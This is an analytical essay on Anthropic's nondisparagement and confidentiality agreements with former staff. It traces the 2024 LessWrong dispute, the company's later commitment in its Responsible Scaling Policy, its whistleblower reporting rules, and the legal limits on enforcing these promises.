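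Habryka is right about any one signer, but the comparison between the companies also depends on how many people signed. OpenAI's threat applied to everyone with vested equity and was very hard to resist. Anthropic's offer seems to have gone mainly to people who received severance, and they could bear the cost of refusing it. Less information was therefore probably lost overall at Anthropic, but nobody outside the company can say how much less without knowing how many people signed.

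He also argued that Anthropic should meet a higher standard than an ordinary start-up because it presents itself as a company that puts safety first and that its employees hold to account. One reader of Nanda's post recalled that people commonly trusted Anthropic because they expected its technical staff to quit or blow the whistle if it went badly wrong. That reassurance is much weaker if the company pays some of those who leave to say nothing. The founder replied that few people had thought about these clauses before the OpenAI scandal, and that legal paperwork takes time to change. That is a fair excuse for not having noticed the problem, but it doesn't justify the clause. McCandlish did not try to justify it either, and wrote that the routine use of such agreements "conflicts with our mission".

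Anthropic's blame for the earlier practice depends partly on whether anyone there chose it. One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought it would be somewhat less bad if an attorney had put the clauses in a first draft unprompted and no employee had ever objected. They thought it would be quite bad if Anthropic's leaders had asked for the clause, or had kept it after a departing employee wanted it removed. Nanda's case doesn't show which happened, because he had not objected to the clause.

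On 28 November 2025 Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, published a long post arguing that the company was untrustworthy unless its governance changed. The post made a new claim that at least one employee had tried to push back on the nondisparagement agreement and that Anthropic had rejected the request. Samin did not name his source. He said that he withheld sources to protect them, was confident that they knew the facts, and had seen supporting documents in some cases, but he did not say whether this was one of them. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who disclosed that about two-thirds of his net worth was in OpenAI shares, complained that the post as a whole made it hard to tell Samin's evidence from his inferences. Ngo suggested reading it as a compilation of links, but Samin gave no link for the claim about the employee.

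Samin's claim is plausible, since companies often refuse to change standard paperwork, but it leaves out most of the details needed to judge it. Samin did not say when the employee objected, whether they wanted to remove the whole clause or only the secrecy requirement, or whether the refusal came from a senior leader or from someone in human resources following a template. If a senior leader refused, Anthropic could no longer explain the clause as boilerplate that nobody had thought about.

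## What Anthropic promised in July 2024

McCandlish set out Anthropic's new position in a comment on Habryka's thread, and added a shorter one when people questioned it. He posted from a new, unverified account, but Jack Clark, another co-founder, confirmed on Twitter on 4 July that the longer comment was the company's official position.

McCandlish announced that new paperwork would leave out the nondisparagement clause, that people who had signed one could say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce it against someone raising safety concerns. This did not release anyone from the old clauses. Readers could easily think it had, and one participant in the thread wrote that the company had "immediately lifted" the secret agreement once it became aware of it. Nanda asked to be released, and his is the only documented release.

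| What Anthropic did | Who benefits | What stays in force |
|---|---|---|
| Began removing the clause from standard agreements | People who leave later | Every agreement already signed |
| Let signers reveal that they had signed | Everyone who signed | The promise not to criticise, and probably secrecy about the money and the reasons for leaving |
| Promised not to enforce the clause against safety concerns | Signers with a safety concern | The duty itself, and probably Anthropic's right to enforce it against other criticism |
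| Released a signer from both clauses | Nanda | Neither clause, as far as he is concerned |

To say that Anthropic "stopped enforcing" its nondisparagement agreements is therefore too broad. It promised not to enforce them on one subject.

### New paperwork and permission to mention the old

McCandlish wrote that the company had been going through its standard agreements since 1 June and removing the terms. He gave no date for finishing. He mentioned only standard agreements, so a lawyer negotiating an unusual departure could presumably still have proposed the clause. Zach Stein-Perlman, who took part in the discussion, thought Anthropic should not use nondisparagement at all.

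New templates do not help people who have already left. Anthropic helped them most by making anyone who had signed a nondisparagement clause "free to state that fact". McCandlish confirmed in his shorter comment that this applied even if a nondisclosure clause had previously prevented it. Nobody had to apply for the permission. A former employee could now say "I can't comment because I signed something", which Nanda's contract had forbidden. This addresses most of the harm caused by concealing the clause, provided that signers hear about the permission and use it.

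Some former employees may not have heard that they could discuss the agreements. McCandlish announced the permission in a forum thread, and he didn't mention writing to former staff in either of his comments. Zvi repeated Habryka's accusation in the newsletter of 5 July without mentioning the reply, so even someone who followed AI news closely could have learned about the agreements but not the permission.

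The permission also seems limited to disclosing the fact of signing. Nanda's confidentiality clause covered the terms of the agreement, including the payment, and the circumstances in which his work ended. McCandlish didn't mention the terms or the circumstances. Nanda published the wording of his clauses only after Anthropic had released him from confidentiality entirely, so his example doesn't show that other signers could do the same.

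### The promise about safety concerns

If a past signer wanted to raise concerns about safety at Anthropic, McCandlish wrote, "we welcome that feedback and will not enforce the non-disparagement agreement". This could release anyone with a safety concern from the entire agreement, or it could cover only what they say about safety, in which case Anthropic could still sue them for complaining about something else.

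Nanda asked whether Anthropic was saying that it would enforce existing agreements on everything except safety. He found this surprising, because a company that thinks it wrong to ask employees who leave in future for a nondisparagement promise should also want to release those who have already made one. As of October 2026, McCandlish had not answered him on LessWrong, where his account still showed only his original two comments. A cautious signer would have had to assume that only safety was exempt.

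McCandlish promised not to enforce the nondisparagement agreement, but his only promise about confidentiality was that people could admit they had signed. The thread did not discuss this gap. His promise would protect a former employee with Nanda's contract who says, "Anthropic tested this model too little." But if the same person adds, "I kept objecting, and that is why they ended my contract," they have described the circumstances of their departure, which the confidentiality clause requires them to keep secret. Listeners would want to know this, because it suggests how the company treats people who object. Anthropic had not ruled out suing over the second statement, though it would look foolish if it did so after welcoming the first.

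McCandlish may even have used "feedback" to mean concerns raised with the company rather than in public. In the same comment he mentioned an anonymous line for reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. An Anthropic employee explained that a person writes a report on an outside company's website, can attach documents, and receives a password for following up. The link is public, so people can use it after they leave. Reports went by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then McCandlish himself. Anyone who didn't trust him could go to the board, where the contact was Daniela Amodei, the sister of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. When another participant pointed out that this made it difficult to complain about the chief executive, the employee agreed to suggest adding a different board member.

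A private reporting line of this kind can help the company correct mistakes, but it does not inform the public. Habryka had complained about the effect on public discussion, so a promise limited to private reports would not have addressed his complaint. McCandlish also wrote of "fostering open dialogue", and his promise is most naturally read as covering public criticism.

### Nanda's release

Nanda wrote in *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, his collection of short LessWrong posts, that after Habryka's thread began, he asked Anthropic to release him. The company freed him from both the nondisparagement and confidentiality clauses. He emphasised that the release covered the whole agreement rather than making an exception for safety. He took this as a good sign, although he was still unsure of Anthropic's position on other people. He encouraged anyone in a similar situation to write to the company's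 human-resources and legal teams, but said he couldn't guarantee that they would release everyone. McCandlish also gave the human-resources address for signers with concerns about their agreements, but didn't say what they could expect.

OpenAI had sent releases to most former employees without waiting for them to ask, but not to those whose agreements were mutual. Anthropic released a man whose agreement was mutual, but only when he asked. The person who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 was briefly allowed to criticise the company but not to mention the old clause. An Anthropic signer who relied only on McCandlish's statement could mention the clause, but could safely criticise the company only about safety.

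A promise not to enforce a nondisparagement agreement is weaker than a release from it, because fear of a lawsuit is only one reason to keep quiet. Beth Barnes, commenting on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, recalled that the risk of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. She thought that having signed probably did have some effect, because she wanted a reputation for keeping her agreements so that labs could trust her with confidential information. A signer with the same motive is still bound by the agreement after Anthropic has promised not to sue. Anthropic has said that it welcomes safety criticism, which a conscientious signer can take as consent, but they would need a release to speak freely about anything else.

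Having to ask for a release is a deterrent, because a former employee who writes to the company is in effect announcing that they might want to criticise it. Asking was probably easy for Nanda, who was broadly a fan of Anthropic and would have seriously considered going back. It would be harder for someone who left after a bitter argument, or whose current job depends on working with Anthropic. The company released Nanda, a friendly former colleague, while people were publicly questioning its agreements. That is weak evidence of how it would answer a hostile former employee, or anyone who asked after the attention had passed.

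### Is lobbying a safety concern?

Once he was free to speak, Nanda discussed Anthropic's political work as well as its research. He was somewhat sad that Clark and Dario Amodei had, as he understood it, said publicly that it was too early to regulate AI, which surprised him because he thought they expected powerful AI fairly soon. He would still have bet that Anthropic would push for more of the policies he supported than any other lab. Others in the discussion were harsher. One had heard from surprisingly many people at leading AI policy organisations that Anthropic's policy work mostly harmed their efforts. Another mentioned rumours that the company had acted against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes.

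Suppose a former employee with the same contract, but no release, had wanted to join in. Anyone who thinks the law would have reduced the danger would consider "Anthropic tried to weaken a law meant to prevent catastrophes" a safety concern. Anthropic could reply that it had objected to a badly drafted bill, and that a disagreement about legislation is politics. McCandlish had written about "safety at Anthropic", which most naturally means what the company does with its own models, though it could also include lobbying.

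Criticism of managers is harder to classify. "The chief executive tells staff one thing and investors another" sounds like an attack on a person's character, and Nanda's clause expressly protected the company's officers. But when no regulator checks what a lab's leaders do, outsiders have to rely on their word, so their honesty is also relevant to safety. "My manager took credit for my work" usually has nothing to do with safety, and in those cases the promise would not protect a signer who said it.

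McCandlish did not define a safety concern or name anyone to settle disputes about what counted as one. Anthropic would decide first, when it chose whether to object, and a judge would decide only if the dispute went to court. A departing employee would have to predict both decisions before speaking. A judge might well interpret a vague promise in favour of the person who relied on it, since the company chose the words. A critic of Anthropic's lobbying would probably be safe, but would have to pay a lawyer to find out. Anthropic later wrote a commitment on safety concerns into its Responsible Scaling Policy, but in July 2024 signers had only this one sentence to rely on.

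### How far a public promise binds the company

Breaking a public promise usually brings embarrassment rather than a lawsuit, because the people who heard it gave nothing in return. Courts in England and the United States can still hold a company to such a promise through waiver or estoppel. Waiver occurs when someone who knows they have a legal right chooses to give it up. Estoppel prevents someone from going back on a clear promise if another person has reasonably relied on it and would suffer if it were broken. The details vary from place to place, and the two ideas often overlap.

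A well-known English case from 1947, *Central London Property Trust v High Trees House*, shows how this works. In 1940 a landlord agreed to halve the rent on a block of London flats because the war had left many of them empty. The tenant, a company that sublet the flats, gave nothing in return. By 1945 the flats were full again and the landlord wanted the original rent. The judge held that the landlord could charge the full amount from then on, but said that it could not have gone back to claim the other half for the war years.

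Something similar would probably happen to McCandlish's promise. If a leaver read it, published a criticism of Anthropic's safety testing and was then sued, they would have a strong defence, because the promise was fairly clear about such a case, a co-founder had confirmed it as official, and the leaver had acted on it. But the company might be able to withdraw the promise for the future by giving notice. Someone who had kept quiet until then would have a much weaker argument, because they had not relied on the promise. A court can also hold Anthropic only to what it promised, so a leaver who criticised its management would first have to show that the promise, which is less clear about that, covered it.

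Informality is another possible problem. Many contracts include a term allowing changes only by signed document, which is why Barnes doubted that OpenAI's email had legal force. English courts generally uphold these terms, although estoppel can still protect a person who relied on a clear assurance. A forum comment is less formal than an email addressed to the signer, and the signer might have to prove that they had seen the comment.

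A proper release avoids most of these problems because it leaves no duty for the company to enforce later. But under English law, a release is normally final only if it is made by formal deed or given in exchange for something. Nanda didn't describe the form of his. If it was just a friendly email, he might in theory have to rely on estoppel too, though he would be in a very good position to do so because he openly discussed and criticised Anthropic in reliance on the release.

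A company that ignores one breach of an agreement usually keeps the right to object to the next, and many contracts state this expressly. Signers therefore can't safely treat an agreement as void because the company didn't sue over a breach. During the argument about OpenAI's contracts, one LessWrong commenter was too optimistic in suggesting that a signer could talk about the agreement and that it would become moot when OpenAI failed to sue.

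### The dispute over "unclear"

McCandlish told signers that they were free to speak and said Anthropic regretted that "some previous agreements were unclear on this point". Habryka replied that this seemed, as far as he could tell, to be "a straightforward lie". He wrote that the agreements he had seen unambiguously prohibited any mention of the nondisparagement clause. Nanda confirmed that his own agreement had been very explicit and said he saw no way he could be misinterpreting it. He added that it would not greatly surprise him if McCandlish hadn't known that it existed.

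McCandlish replied in his shorter comment that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential nondisparagement agreement, and that everyone was now free to talk about having signed one. Habryka still wanted him to confirm, on the record, that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign such agreements. Another participant thought "unclear" was an acceptable word for a spokesperson. Someone else offered to bet that a random reader would take it to mean the agreements were merely unclear, but guessed that McCandlish had been genuinely confused.

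McCandlish's sentence could be literally true, because some agreements may have been unclear even though Nanda's was not. Someone who signed the start-up severance letter, for example, could wonder whether they were allowed to disclose their promise not to criticise the company. If some of Anthropic's American agreements were like that letter, "unclear" was a fair description of them.

McCandlish's sentence did not fairly describe Nanda's agreement, which expressly forbade disclosing that it existed. The sentence was misleading because a reader who saw nothing else would have wrongly concluded that Anthropic had never plainly forbidden anyone to mention the clause. Whether McCandlish lied depends on what he knew when he wrote it, and nobody has produced evidence about that. Nanda's innocent explanation is plausible, particularly because his contract was a British consultancy agreement that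 a founder in San Francisco might never have read.

Ignorance is a weaker excuse for Anthropic than for McCandlish. The company had drafted or approved the contracts, spent a month reviewing its standard ones by its own account, and endorsed the comment through Clark. The shorter comment is harder to defend than the original because Habryka had pointed out the error by then. McCandlish could have written that some agreements did prohibit disclosure and that he had been wrong to call them unclear. He conceded only that Anthropic wasn't denying it. The concession was accurate but grudging, and it didn't correct the misleading word.

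### Mutual agreements

McCandlish also wrote that Anthropic would "of course continue to honor" its own nondisparagement and nondisclosure obligations, for example those from mutual agreements. The company would therefore stay quiet about the people who had left, whatever they were now allowed to reveal. OpenAI's exception in May instead held former employees to their promises if the company had made the same promises to them.

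That is legally possible because each side of a mutual agreement makes the other a separate promise, and either can release the other while remaining bound. Nanda's release fits this description, since he reported that Anthropic had freed him from his obligations and did not mention freeing Anthropic from its own. The arrangement favours former employees. If one raised a safety concern that Anthropic considered quite wrong, the company might have to word its reply carefully to avoid disparaging them.

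Some commenters suspected that Anthropic's founders were under mutual agreements with OpenAI, which Piper had also thought likely. Jacob Hilton's strong guess was that OpenAI's exception referred only to the group that left to start Anthropic and perhaps a handful of other senior people. Another participant suggested that Dario and Daniela Amodei, Clark and McCandlish might still be bound, and asked if that was right.

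This is conjecture, since none of the people suggesting it had seen a contract between OpenAI and any of the founders. One commenter argued that such a contract would explain why Anthropic's executives never criticized OpenAI and refused to say why they had left. But executives have other reasons not to attack a competitor in public, including the chance that the competitor will respond. The journalist Karen Hao also reported that Dario Amodei regularly used the phrases "unlike Sam" and "unlike OpenAI" in Anthropic meetings, which is some evidence against the idea. Someone who had promised not to disparage OpenAI to anyone would probably have been more careful, although people say things in company meetings that they would never publish.

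### Why July and not May

One reader in the thread asked why Anthropic had taken so long. The reader argued that Anthropic should have revealed its use of nondisparagement agreements when the OpenAI story broke, not after Habryka had made the matter public and people had begun to examine Anthropic.

Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted the central passage of Piper's report the day it appeared. Anyone at Anthropic who knew the wording of Nanda's agreement would have recognised both the ban on criticism and the requirement to keep that ban secret. In the discussion that followed on LessWrong, someone asked whether there was any evidence that Anthropic or Google DeepMind did not use nondisparagement agreements. The open letter in June then asked every advanced AI company to give up agreements that prohibited criticism about risks. Anthropic had several occasions to explain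 its own practice before Habryka forced it to.

The best reply is the date in McCandlish's comment. If Anthropic began removing the terms on 1 June, it did so about two weeks after the OpenAI story and about a month before Habryka's accusation, so it was not reacting to its own exposure, though it was probably reacting to OpenAI's. The date comes from the company, and nobody has published templates from before and after the change, but there is no particular reason to doubt it. Large companies also tend to finish checking their contracts before announcing anything about them.

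This answers the charge that Anthropic acted only because someone had caught it, but it doesn't explain why past signers had to wait. Rewriting templates takes time and lawyers, but McCandlish needed only one sentence to give every signer permission to speak, and the company could have sent that sentence in May. Nanda had left two years earlier and was still bound by both clauses when the thread began.

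## The commitment in the Responsible Scaling Policy

Three months after McCandlish's comment, Anthropic added a commitment on nondisparagement to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The commitment allows Anthropic to pay a departing employee to accept a nondisparagement clause, as long as the employee remains free to raise safety concerns and to tell people that the clause exists.

Most of the policy is about AI models, including which abilities would make them dangerous and what Anthropic plans to do about each. The promise about contracts comes near the end, in a short list of governance rules. It is item 5 of section 4, under the heading "Employee agreements", in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to be the latest version.

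### From version 1.0 to version 3.4

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, contained eight procedural commitments, none of which concerned the agreements staff sign. The closest was a plan to let people report breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wished, by the time the company's models required the next level of precautions.

Anthropic (2024) added the item on employee agreements in version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024. The changelog for that version mentions "new procedures related to internal governance" but does not name the item. The item's wording is identical in versions 2.0, 2.2, 3.0 and 3.4, and the changelogs for the versions in between record no change to it.

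When Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0 in February 2026, it dropped its commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It kept the much smaller commitment about contracts but changed the rules around it.

| Version | Promise about nondisparagement | What the board hears about breaches | What the public hears about breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
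| 1.0 (September 2023) | None | A quarterly report on implementation, including any deficiencies | Nothing promised |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Two sentences | Regular updates on substantial cases and overall trends | Periodic information on internal reports of possible breaches |
| 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) | The same two sentences | Quarterly updates on all reports, substantiated or not | Anthropic "may" announce a substantiated report that involves a material safety risk |

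The board should now receive more information than before, but the governance rules require Anthropic to disclose less to the public. Under the older rules, outsiders might have learned from the periodic releases whether anyone had complained about a severance agreement.

### What the two sentences cover

In the first sentence, Anthropic promises not to impose on its staff, job applicants or former employees any nondisparagement duty that "could impede or discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns" about the company. The word "publicly" makes clear that the promise covers public criticism, which McCandlish had left uncertain by writing only of welcoming "feedback". Because the promise also covers duties that could "discourage" people, a clause could break it, on a natural reading, even if the clause made an exception for safety criticism. For example, signers might have to repay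 six months' salary whenever a remark turned out not to be about safety, which could frighten them out of raising safety concerns.

Under the second sentence, any nondisparagement clause must leave the signer free to raise safety concerns and must not "preclude disclosure of the existence of that clause". A signer can therefore say that they signed one, which Nanda's contract had forbidden. But this right covers only the clause's existence, so Anthropic could still ask the signer to keep the wording and the payment secret.

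Read literally, the second sentence doesn't address the problem in Nanda's contract, where a separate confidentiality clause covered the existence of the whole agreement and so stopped him from mentioning the nondisparagement clause. Anthropic could in theory offer someone the same two clauses, add a safety exception to the nondisparagement clause, and argue that this clause did not itself prevent disclosure. That defence would be absurd, and the contract would probably break the first sentence anyway, because people who can't explain their position are less likely to speak. The policy could have avoided the question by stating that no term of any agreement would prevent someone from disclosing a nondisparagement clause.

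The first sentence also leaves out consultants, and Nanda was formally a consultant. The second sentence is not limited to particular kinds of people, so its two exceptions would apply to a consultant, but the first sentence's broader protection against being discouraged would not.

Anthropic gives the outside experts who review its risk reports more freedom than it gives former employees with nondisparagement clauses. The experts must protect confidential information, but Anthropic otherwise promises not to restrict what they publish, including concerns about its conduct during the review. A former employee with such a clause could make a similar complaint only if it counted as a safety concern.

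The policy is weaker than McCandlish's announcement in one respect. He wrote that Anthropic was removing nondisparagement terms from its standard agreements, but the policy would let the company put them back with two exceptions. Zvi had described almost exactly this arrangement as reasonably normal. The June 2024 open letter had also asked companies not to enforce old agreements or retaliate through vested equity, and the policy's item on employee agreements mentions neither.

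Anthropic has still not defined "safety concerns". The ordinary meaning of the term is broader than catastrophic risk, and nothing in the commitment narrows it. But the policy focuses on catastrophic risks, so the exception could be read as covering only those. That reading would protect a warning about biological weapons but perhaps not one about a chatbot that gives dangerous advice to people in distress. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, makes the judgment calls on what it means. A footnote added in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, said the company would resolve unintended ambiguities according to the judgment of that officer or the chief executive. A critic of Anthropic's leaders would therefore depend, at least at first, on those leaders' view of what counts as a safety concern.

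### Applying the promise

Suppose a researcher leaves in 2026 after signing a nondisparagement clause with the two exceptions. She tells a journalist that Anthropic released a model before it finished testing for dangerous abilities. The commitment clearly covers her, and Anthropic can't use the clause against her. If she also hands over the unpublished test results, she may break the confidentiality agreement she signed when she joined, which the commitment doesn't address.

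A manager who complains about a toxic culture is in a more difficult position. Bullying becomes a safety problem if the people being bullied were asking for more testing. The manager would be safer saying "my team stopped reporting problems with the model because they got shouted at" than "my boss is a bully", even if both describe the same events. Few people can speak that carefully in an interview, so he may decide not to give one. The clause would then have discouraged him from raising a safety concern, which is what the first sentence forbids. This argument would rule out almost any clause that protects managers from criticism, including many that the second sentence seems to allow. Anthropic presumably does not read its promise so broadly.

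A former policy employee who criticises the company's lobbying has a better case under the policy than under the July 2024 comment. In the comment, McCandlish wrote of safety "at Anthropic", while the policy covers safety concerns "about Anthropic", which can more easily include lobbying. The rewritten policy also strengthens her case because it requires Anthropic to publish safety roadmaps with goals for its policy work, alongside those for security and the behaviour of its models. Since the company counts policy work among its own safety measures, it could hardly claim that criticism of that work has nothing to do with safety. Her case would be weaker if she criticised its lobbying on copyright or tax.

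The promise does the least for people who signed in 2022, because it covers obligations Anthropic "will not impose" and agreements it might offer, and their clauses were already two years old. It does mention former employees, so they could argue that holding them to an old clause counts as imposing it. But many people sign their severance papers after their last day, and the mention may be meant only for them. Someone who signed in 2022 would do better to rely on the July 2024 statement, or to ask for a release as Nanda did.

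### Reporting a breach

A severance contract without the two exceptions would break the policy, so an employee could report it through the same process as a skipped safety test. Under version 3.4, staff can report a possible breach anonymously or by name. They can choose who receives the report from a group that includes the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document what it finds and protect the person from retaliation.

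The detailed rules are in the RSP Noncompliance and Anti-Retaliation Policy, which Anthropic published in December 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit founded in Berlin that supports people who report wrongdoing at AI companies, described the policy in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Anthropic wrote the rules for employees and board members, although research partners and outside evaluators also seem able to use the reporting process. Anonymous reports go through NAVEX, an outside reporting service.

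Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, by then Jared Kaplan, another of Anthropic's founders. Reports about Kaplan went to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, who had already been the alternative contact in July 2024.

Anthropic revised the rules in February 2026 and published the new version on 24 March. According to Anthropic's log of policy updates (2026), the revision added reporting channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal option could help an employee who is puzzled by a clause in their exit papers but does not want to make a formal accusation. In *AI Companies*, AIWI quoted an anonymous insider at an unnamed lab who knew little about the lab's whistleblowing procedures and felt uncomfortable asking.

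Anthropic has given fewer public details about what happens when staff take their concerns outside the company. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, surveyed those companies before Anthropic published its rules. Its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) records that Anthropic had described its protection for external reporting, which usually means going to the authorities. For people who want to speak to journalists or the public, Anthropic's clearest commitment is the item on employee agreements.

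The reporting process is weaker for this commitment because people often first see a severance agreement in their last days at a company. They would have to report a bad clause while deciding whether to take the money, or after leaving, when they are no longer the "Anthropic staff" to whom the company promises the process. In 2024 the anonymous link also worked for former staff, but it is less clear that they could count on every protection current staff receive.

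### A partial policy, and what other companies publish

AIWI called the published policy partial because it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had not published the internal policies that covered other misconduct, including most violations of the law. This limit doesn't affect a complaint about a nondisparagement clause, but an employee who suspected accounting fraud would have had to rely on an unpublished policy.

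AIWI also asked about the legal basis for Anthropic's statement that the law protects staff from retaliation when they raise concerns about the policy internally. The question matters because whistleblower laws usually protect reports of illegal conduct, and breaking a voluntary policy is often legal. If the law does not cover such a report, the employee has only Anthropic's promise not to retaliate.

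The risk of reporting internally is considerable in other industries. AIWI cited figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets and rewards people who report fraud. Three-quarters of successful whistleblowers had first raised the problem inside their company, as had the people in 95% of documented retaliation cases. If both figures described the same group, people who started internally would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who didn't (95/75 divided by 5/25). They describe different groups, so the true ratio could be quite different. Part of the gap is also to be expected, because a company can't punish someone for a report it never hears about.

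AIWI was nevertheless pleased, and called Anthropic the first major AI company to publish such a policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, made the same point in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* Nobody forced Anthropic to publish the document, but the praise still seems generous. Anthropic had been through an embarrassing dispute about its severance agreements the year before, and a Californian law with whistleblower protections was due to take effect within weeks. AIWI itself had been campaigning for publication since July 2025, with more than 35 signatories.

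AIWI asks companies first to publish their policy and then to publish evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous and the proportion of people who leave after making one. Anthropic promised to monitor compliance through internal and external reviews, which AIWI described as a first among leading AI companies, but it did not promise to publish the results.

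OpenAI had published its own policy in October 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the version released on 12 January, is much broader than Anthropic's. It covers AI safety, applicable laws and company policies, and its examples include financial misconduct. The Information reported the change under the headline "OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy", which was a fair description of the difference in scope.

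A broad reporting channel isn't necessarily independent, though. Before the revision, Transformer criticised OpenAI for routing reports through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against those reports. Anthropic had a similar problem in December 2025, when the two people named to receive reports were both founders of the company.

AIWI promised an in-depth evaluation of both companies' policies. It has since published a full evaluation of OpenAI's 2024 policy and a preliminary one of the policy that replaced it, but apparently none of Anthropic's. OpenAI received the findings before publishing its revised policy, although it told AIWI that it was already working on the revision.

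Other companies have published less. AIWI reported that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had yet to publish their policies when OpenAI released its new one. Google told the Future of Life Institute that its code of conduct is public and that several internal policies cover whistleblowing, according to *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). The institute also scored eight companies' policies in *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). Three companies, presumably including Anthropic, scored 10 for explicitly protecting people who report broken safety commitments, and the other five scored zero. One company, which AIWI has not named, responded to AIWI's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

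### Outside checks and enforcement

Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance with the policy about once a year. The reviewer checks whether the company met the "main procedural commitments", not whether it achieved good results. A reviewer could check the commitment on employee agreements by reading the current templates and a sample of signed contracts. But Anthropic does not have to count it among the main commitments, and no published review appears to mention it.

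Anthropic has published one list of its shortfalls in following the policy, in October 2024. It admitted to four, including a round of model tests that it finished three days late. None concerned employee agreements, but the list covered the first version of the policy, which had no rule about them.

Outsiders can't infer much from the lack of complaints. Anthropic has promised that anyone who signs a nondisparagement clause can reveal it, but if it broke that promise by hiding the clause again, the signer couldn't easily tell anyone. The public might then hear nothing, as it might if Anthropic had stopped using the clauses altogether. Samin also did not say when Anthropic refused the employee who objected to the clause. A refusal before October 2024 would have broken no published rule, but a later one would have broken this promise if the employee was asking for permission to raise safety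 concerns or to disclose the clause.

The board can end this promise by changing the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body. Version 2.0 committed Anthropic to publishing changes before they took effect. Version 3.4 allows it to publish them on the same day, so it could drop the promise and offer the old clause within a day. It would have to record the deletion in a public changelog, and critics would notice. People who had already signed contracts with the exceptions would keep them, because Anthropic can't remove a term from a signed contract by editing its policy. A departing employee therefore has reason to check that the exceptions are in the contract itself.

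A signer whose contract lacked the exceptions could try to use estoppel to hold Anthropic to the policy, as they could with McCandlish's comment. The policy is a better basis because it is formal, approved by the board and explicit about public criticism. But the signer would still have to hire a lawyer and persuade a court.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, might offer another way to enforce the commitment. It requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a developer that fails to follow its own. If the Responsible Scaling Policy were Anthropic's framework under SB 53, a nondisparagement clause that broke the policy might expose the company to a fine. But Anthropic seems to have kept the two apart. It calls the policy voluntary and says in a footnote that it addresses SB 53's requirements in "separate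 compliance frameworks". The attorney general could therefore probably enforce the commitment only if Anthropic had repeated it there, and a framework about catastrophic risk has no obvious reason to mention severance contracts. The law's own whistleblower protections apply whatever Anthropic writes in its policy. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws containing such protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

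## Confidentiality duties that remain, and the limits set by law

A former Anthropic researcher who never signed a nondisparagement clause can tell a newspaper, "The company is reckless." If the reporter asks how she knows, she may have to refuse to answer, because the confidentiality agreement she accepted when she joined still applies.

### Criticism and disclosure

Nondisparagement clauses restrict criticism, while confidentiality agreements restrict disclosure. For example, "Anthropic is careless about biological weapons" is criticism. "The new model scored 62% on the virus test" is disclosure, even if the speaker means it as praise. Someone bound by both kinds of agreement would breach both by saying "It scored 62% and they released it anyway."

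The confidentiality agreement that technology workers sign when they join a company typically covers anything the company has not made public, such as source code, unpublished research, product plans, customer data and information from business partners. It does not cover the employee's general skills or information that is already public. The duty often lasts as long as the information stays secret.

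AI companies have better reasons than most companies for confidentiality agreements. A rival or a foreign government could save a great deal of money by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and the model runs on. Some confidential information is also dangerous in itself. A detailed record of how a model helped testers design a virus would help someone who wanted to make one, so a general right to publish anything related to safety would be a bad idea.

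The evidence for a safety warning is usually confidential too. It may be a test of an unreleased model, a message in which a manager decides to skip such a test, or a weakness in the company's security. Outsiders can't easily reproduce it, so they have to take the critic's word, while the company can reply by publishing whichever facts support its side. Daniel Kokotajlo was in this position after he left OpenAI.

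The signatories of the June 2024 open letter saw this problem. *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024) covered the letter for TIME. The signatories asked companies to allow criticism and not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. They accepted that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that staff should first use an anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and an independent expert body if the company had an adequate one. The commitment in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy partly meets the request about criticism, but it has no equivalent for the request about confidential information.

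### Anthropic's confidentiality terms

The wording of the confidentiality agreement that Anthropic's staff sign does not appear to be public. Nanda posted no terms about research or trade secrets.

Anthropic had to publish many of its contracts when it applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, sorted the 33 exhibits filed with the application. Fourteen are material contracts on subjects including equity plans, severance and office leases. The list includes no employee confidentiality agreement, which is unsurprising because American securities rules require companies to file their pay arrangements with top executives but generally not other employees' standard paperwork. The severance exhibit therefore probably concerns executives and may reveal little about what a departing researcher signs.

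The exhibits do contain one penalty for people who leave. Anthropic created a class of voting stock, Class E, for its employees, and a holder who goes to work for a competitor loses it. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the stock as having no economic rights and a vote only on certain limited matters. Unlike OpenAI's old threat, then, the penalty would take no money from a researcher who moved to a rival, only a small say in the company. As Rijo described it, the rule applies to joining competitors, not to criticising Anthropic or revealing its secrets.

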